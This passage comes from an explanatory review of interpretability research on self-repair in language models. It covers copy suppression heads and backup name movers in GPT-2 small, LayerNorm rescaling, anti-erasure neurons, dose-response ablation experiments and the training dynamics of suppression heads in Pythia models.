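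The perpendicular part probably carries some information about which name the name movers copied. In the weights analysis, several backup heads respond to which name was copied, but they seem to get little of that information from the unembedding direction. The residual stream can represent a name in more than one way, as the first MLP's re-encoding of tokens shows. But the perpendicular part could also carry more general information, such as the fact that a name has been copied.

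### Repair between the two negative heads

L11H10 partly backs up L10H7 through the same mechanism that makes both heads respond to the name movers. L10H7 runs first and lowers John's logit, which leaves L11H10 with a weaker prediction to suppress. If researchers ablate L10H7, the prediction stays strong and L11H10 suppresses it more. Suppose L10H7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and L11H10 lowers it by 0.6 more than usual when L10H7 is ablated. Ablating L10H7 would then raise the logit difference by only 0.9.

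In the naming task, this kind of self-repair makes the model worse because it restores part of the suppression of the right answer. This makes sense as a side effect of two heads following the same rule one after the other, but it would be strange for a mechanism designed to protect performance.

Cutting L10H7's indirect paths raises loss on ordinary text, which fits this picture because L11H10 then suppresses tokens that L10H7 has already suppressed. When McDougall and colleagues left the path to L11H10 intact, loss rose half as much, by 0.0008. But the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was about 0.003 in both cases. This surprised the researchers, and it weakens the evidence from the loss figures.

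Ahmad and colleagues found further evidence of the connection in the naming task. They gradually changed the name signal in the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and measured how the later heads responded. L11H10's response was weak and irregular when L10H7 could also respond. When they controlled L10H7's output as well as the name movers' output, L11H10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep.

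This interaction makes it hard to divide the 39% between the two heads. Removing the name movers gives L11H10 less of John's prediction to suppress, but it also makes L10H7 suppress John less, which leaves L11H10 more to suppress. L11H10's measured share is the net result of these opposing effects, so it understates how strongly L11H10 would respond to the name movers if L10H7 did not react.

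## Tests of the account from 2024 to 2026

The 39% figure comes from one narrow task. Later researchers measured self-repair on ordinary text and in larger models, and changed the name movers' output gradually instead of only switching it off. Their results support the basic logic of copy suppression, but they also found a cause of repair that doesn't depend on later components reacting.

### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

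Two of the *Copy Suppression* researchers ran the first broad test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using text from The Pile, the collection behind Pythia's training. They tracked the logit of the token that actually came next, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta d_h$$

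where $\Delta \text{logit}$ is the change in that token's logit and $\Delta d_h$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For many heads in later layers, repair occurred on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually partial, so ablation still lowered the correct logit on average. It also varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping. For one head in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much damage ablation would do.

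Partial repair is a smaller problem for researchers than results on the naming task suggested. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can still identify most of them from ablation scores that are somewhat too low. The 5% fall that Wang and colleagues saw after removing all three name movers looks like an extreme case.

### Repair from rescaling

Some of the heads that showed repair were in the last layer of Pythia models. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP receives the output of a last-layer head as input. Only the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by a factor proportional to its length, can respond.

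If $\sigma$ is that factor before the ablation and $\sigma'$ the factor after it, the logit of a last-layer head's target token changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta d_h$$

where $\ell$ is the token's original logit, measured from the average over the vocabulary. A head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in a similar direction to other components that predict it too. Removing the head then shortens the vector, $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$, and LayerNorm amplifies everything that remains. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. That is 0.19 of self-repair from arithmetic alone.

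The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in a small Pythia model, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct logit even when that head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. This is only a rough guide, because they used the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to avoid values too extreme to interpret. Their discussion also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and repair of 0.3, LayerNorm repair of 0.15 would be 30% of the direct effect but half of the total repair.

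This 30% and the 39% from copy suppression are fractions of different quantities, so adding them does not give the share of self-repair that the two explain together. The 30% is a fraction of a single ablated head's contribution, averaged over several models and ordinary text. The 39% is a fraction of the change in later components after researchers removed several name movers from GPT-2 small.

Rescaling also matters less for a logit difference, because it amplifies the logits of both names. The gain is the original difference multiplied by $\sigma/\sigma' - 1$. With the naming task's average difference of 3.56 and a ratio of 1.02, the gain is about 0.07. Removing several name movers at once could change the ratio more, but the change would have to be large to explain the repair in that task.

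### Neurons that follow the same logic

McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers that lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons. They use "erasure" to mean that a later component partly cancels an earlier one's contribution in response to it. When the earlier component is removed, the cancellation disappears too, an effect they call "anti-erasure".

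Copy suppression produces repair in the same way, with an attention head in place of the neuron. In both cases, the earlier contribution must cause the later one. If a third component independently caused both, removing the earlier contribution would leave the later one in place and there would be no repair.

To look for such neurons, the researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of a small Pythia model and selected the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measuring the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's role. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the top neuron out of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40%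 of cases.

However, the neurons responsible change with the text. In the Pythia example, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layers studied also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. Anti-erasure extends the logic of copy suppression to MLPs, but its neurons are therefore much harder to describe than L10H7, which follows a similar rule across the vocabulary.

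It is less clear to what extent larger models have heads like L10H7. In the November 2024 version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues reported that suppression heads were weaker in Meta's Llama-2 models than in GPT-2 small. The Llama-2 heads involved in the naming task also did not split into positive and negative groups, so there is no obvious pair of heads whose share of the repair one could compare with the 39%.

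### Heads that leave finished work alone

Erasure explains why a loss can be smaller than expected, but not why a backup head starts copying a name. Rushing and Nanda suggested that the iterative inference hypothesis could explain this. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final prediction, and each layer tends to reduce the estimate's error. Several heads may be able to perform the same task. The first head to detect a signal that the task is needed performs it and writes another signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If researchers ablate the first head, the signal that the task is needed remains in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it.

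There is some direct evidence for this. Backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, so they don't act only when the name movers fail. In the naming task, they start copying when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also respond to their own output. Adding three times the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input reduced the head's direct effect, as expected if the output signals that the task is already done. But other heads became stronger.

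The hypothesis doesn't fit every part of the model. Induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have backups. S-inhibition heads depend on several earlier steps, which later layers can't easily repeat. The researchers presented the idea as speculative, and it is more plausible for simple tasks, such as copying a name, than for the whole network.

### Changing the name signal by degrees

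Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair comes from components that always respond in proportion to their input, rather than components that switch on after damage. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two because it only compares a normal model with a damaged one, so they tested this by changing the input in steps.

For the naming task, they paired each sentence with a copy that had the two names exchanged, so that John was the right answer in one and Mary in the other. They then moved the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 from their normal values towards their values on the partner sentence. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 halfway and −1 after a complete swap. At each dose, they measured a later head's contribution by replacing its output with its output on the partner sentence, under the matching dose, and recording how far the right name's lead over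 the wrong one fell. They fitted

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is head $r$'s contribution, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the name movers and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. They call a head with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the name movers' support for the right name weakens. A head with a positive slope is a relay.

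Zero, mean and resample ablation each give the name movers a dose on this scale, but the researcher does not choose the dose. The average dose under mean ablation is close to 0, but for L9H6 the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs. Some of the noise in self-repair could therefore come from giving different sentences different doses.

The test covered ten heads in layers 10 and 11, with 300 sentence pairs at each dose:

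| Head | Slope | Fits the rule |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | −0.035 | No |
| L11H9 | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | −0.012 | No |
| L10H1 | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads that fit the rule are counterweights, and L10H7's slope is seven times the next largest. Going from the normal model to the halfway point raises its contribution by about 0.89 logits. (The researchers describe L11H6 as a published backup head, but it is not among the eight that Wang and colleagues listed.)

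For L10H7, this restates copy suppression more generally. When a complete swap makes the name movers copy Mary instead of John, the head should suppress Mary and raise the score, so copy suppression predicts a negative slope. The experiment adds evidence that the response is gradual. The heads' slopes also correlated with how well the name movers' output matched each head's query weights (rank correlation 0.82), but not with how well it matched the key or value weights. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers affect later heads by changing where those heads attend.

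The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. The fitted lines predicted the results at doses ½ and −½ well, except for two clear misses, both for L10H7. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve could predict the results just as well. The normal model also accounts for more than a third of the weight in the fits, and two of the heads fail the test without it.

Applying the argument to backup heads raises a larger problem. L10H10 copies the name after an ablation, yet its slope is tiny, possibly because the doses change which name the name movers support but preserve whatever their outputs have in common on the two sentences. If part of that shared output indicates that *some* name has been copied, it remains at every dose, while an ablation can remove it. A backup head that becomes active only when this signal disappears would barely respond to the doses. Ahmad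 and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only under ablation, so this experiment is not enough to support the single explanation they propose for self-repair.

Their main evidence for a general rule comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. Of 81 neurons and other small units downstream of the main signal, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had chosen units whose weights were connected to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions do not describe the models as a whole. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked. This is consistent with the earlier 30%, because deleting a signal often shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with its opposite need not.

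### Removing whole groups of heads

If the negative heads work by copy suppression, removing them should raise the logit difference much less when the name movers are already gone. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) ablated combinations of the three name movers, two negative heads and eight backup heads in GPT-2 small. With mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270. If the effects were independent, removing both groups would raise it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136.

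Removing the negative heads adds 2.27 logits when the name movers are present but only 0.44 when they are absent. The remaining gain is compatible with copy suppression, since backup heads copy the name and the negative heads can then suppress it. Zero ablation produced a similar interaction.

A second experiment tested which interactions between groups of heads help predict the result of ablating a new combination of heads. It used 240 combinations of ablated heads and 256 name pairs, on one sentence template. A model that treated the three groups as independent had an average error of 0.386 logits. Allowing the name movers and negative heads to interact reduced this to 0.259, while allowing the name movers and backup heads to interact reduced it only to 0.377. These figures show that predictions of ablation results in this circuit need to account for suppression that depends on copying.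 They don't give a new estimate of the negative heads' share of self-repair, because they include indirect effects and the second experiment's results depend on which combinations were sampled.

Gong and colleagues provide another check on the balance between the two kinds of repair. When they removed the name movers, the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads on the logit difference rose by 1.11. The combined effect of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 include the two negative heads, so reduced suppression could account for a large part of the repair. When the researchers ranked heads by the increase in their direct effect, L10H7 was repeatedly in the top eight.

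They also checked whether LayerNorm could be creating the apparent backup behaviour. Their method ranks heads by how much more ablating them matters once the name movers are removed. They repeated it with every LayerNorm's scale factor fixed at its normal value. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in ablation effect, and the ranking separated them from other heads better, with its score rising from 0.941 to 0.983 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Rescaling therefore can't explain most of the backup effect in this task. This control did not test copy suppression.

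### Copying comes first

These ablations don't explain why training produces suppressing heads. Earlier work suggested that the heads hedge against confident mistakes or correct naive copying. A third possibility, which follows from McGrath and colleagues' conjecture about robustness, is that training rewards self-repair directly. Snapshots from training can help narrow down the explanations by showing what the model was doing before the heads developed.

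Dahiya and Blondin tracked performance on the naming task during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three models tended to give the repeated name a higher probability than the right one. In the smallest, the share of sentences where the right name had the higher probability fell to 32% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model's loss on ordinary text kept improving. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

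At that low point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference in every model. When the researchers changed which name these heads read at the first mention of the subject, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

At the low point in performance, the head that later suppressed the repeated name was almost inactive. In the smallest model, it placed less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. A thousand steps later, as performance recovered, it placed 85% there. The researchers then put the head's final weights into the model from the low point and changed nothing else. In the smallest model, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.849. The difference at the end of training was 3.790, so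 one head's weights recovered 35% of the total improvement. The figures for the two larger models were 68% and 41%.

This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, because the mistake existed before the correction and the mature head could reduce it immediately. But the order alone doesn't prove that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might determine the order instead. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

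The comparison with L10H7 is also limited because the Pythia heads suppress the repeated subject, whereas L10H7 suppresses the indirect object. In the finished models, the Pythia heads attend strongly to the repeated name even though the models assign a higher probability to the other name. The heads may be responding to the repetition itself, or to an earlier prediction that later layers override. Their development is evidence that suppression can develop as a correction to copying, but it does not show how L10H7 formed.
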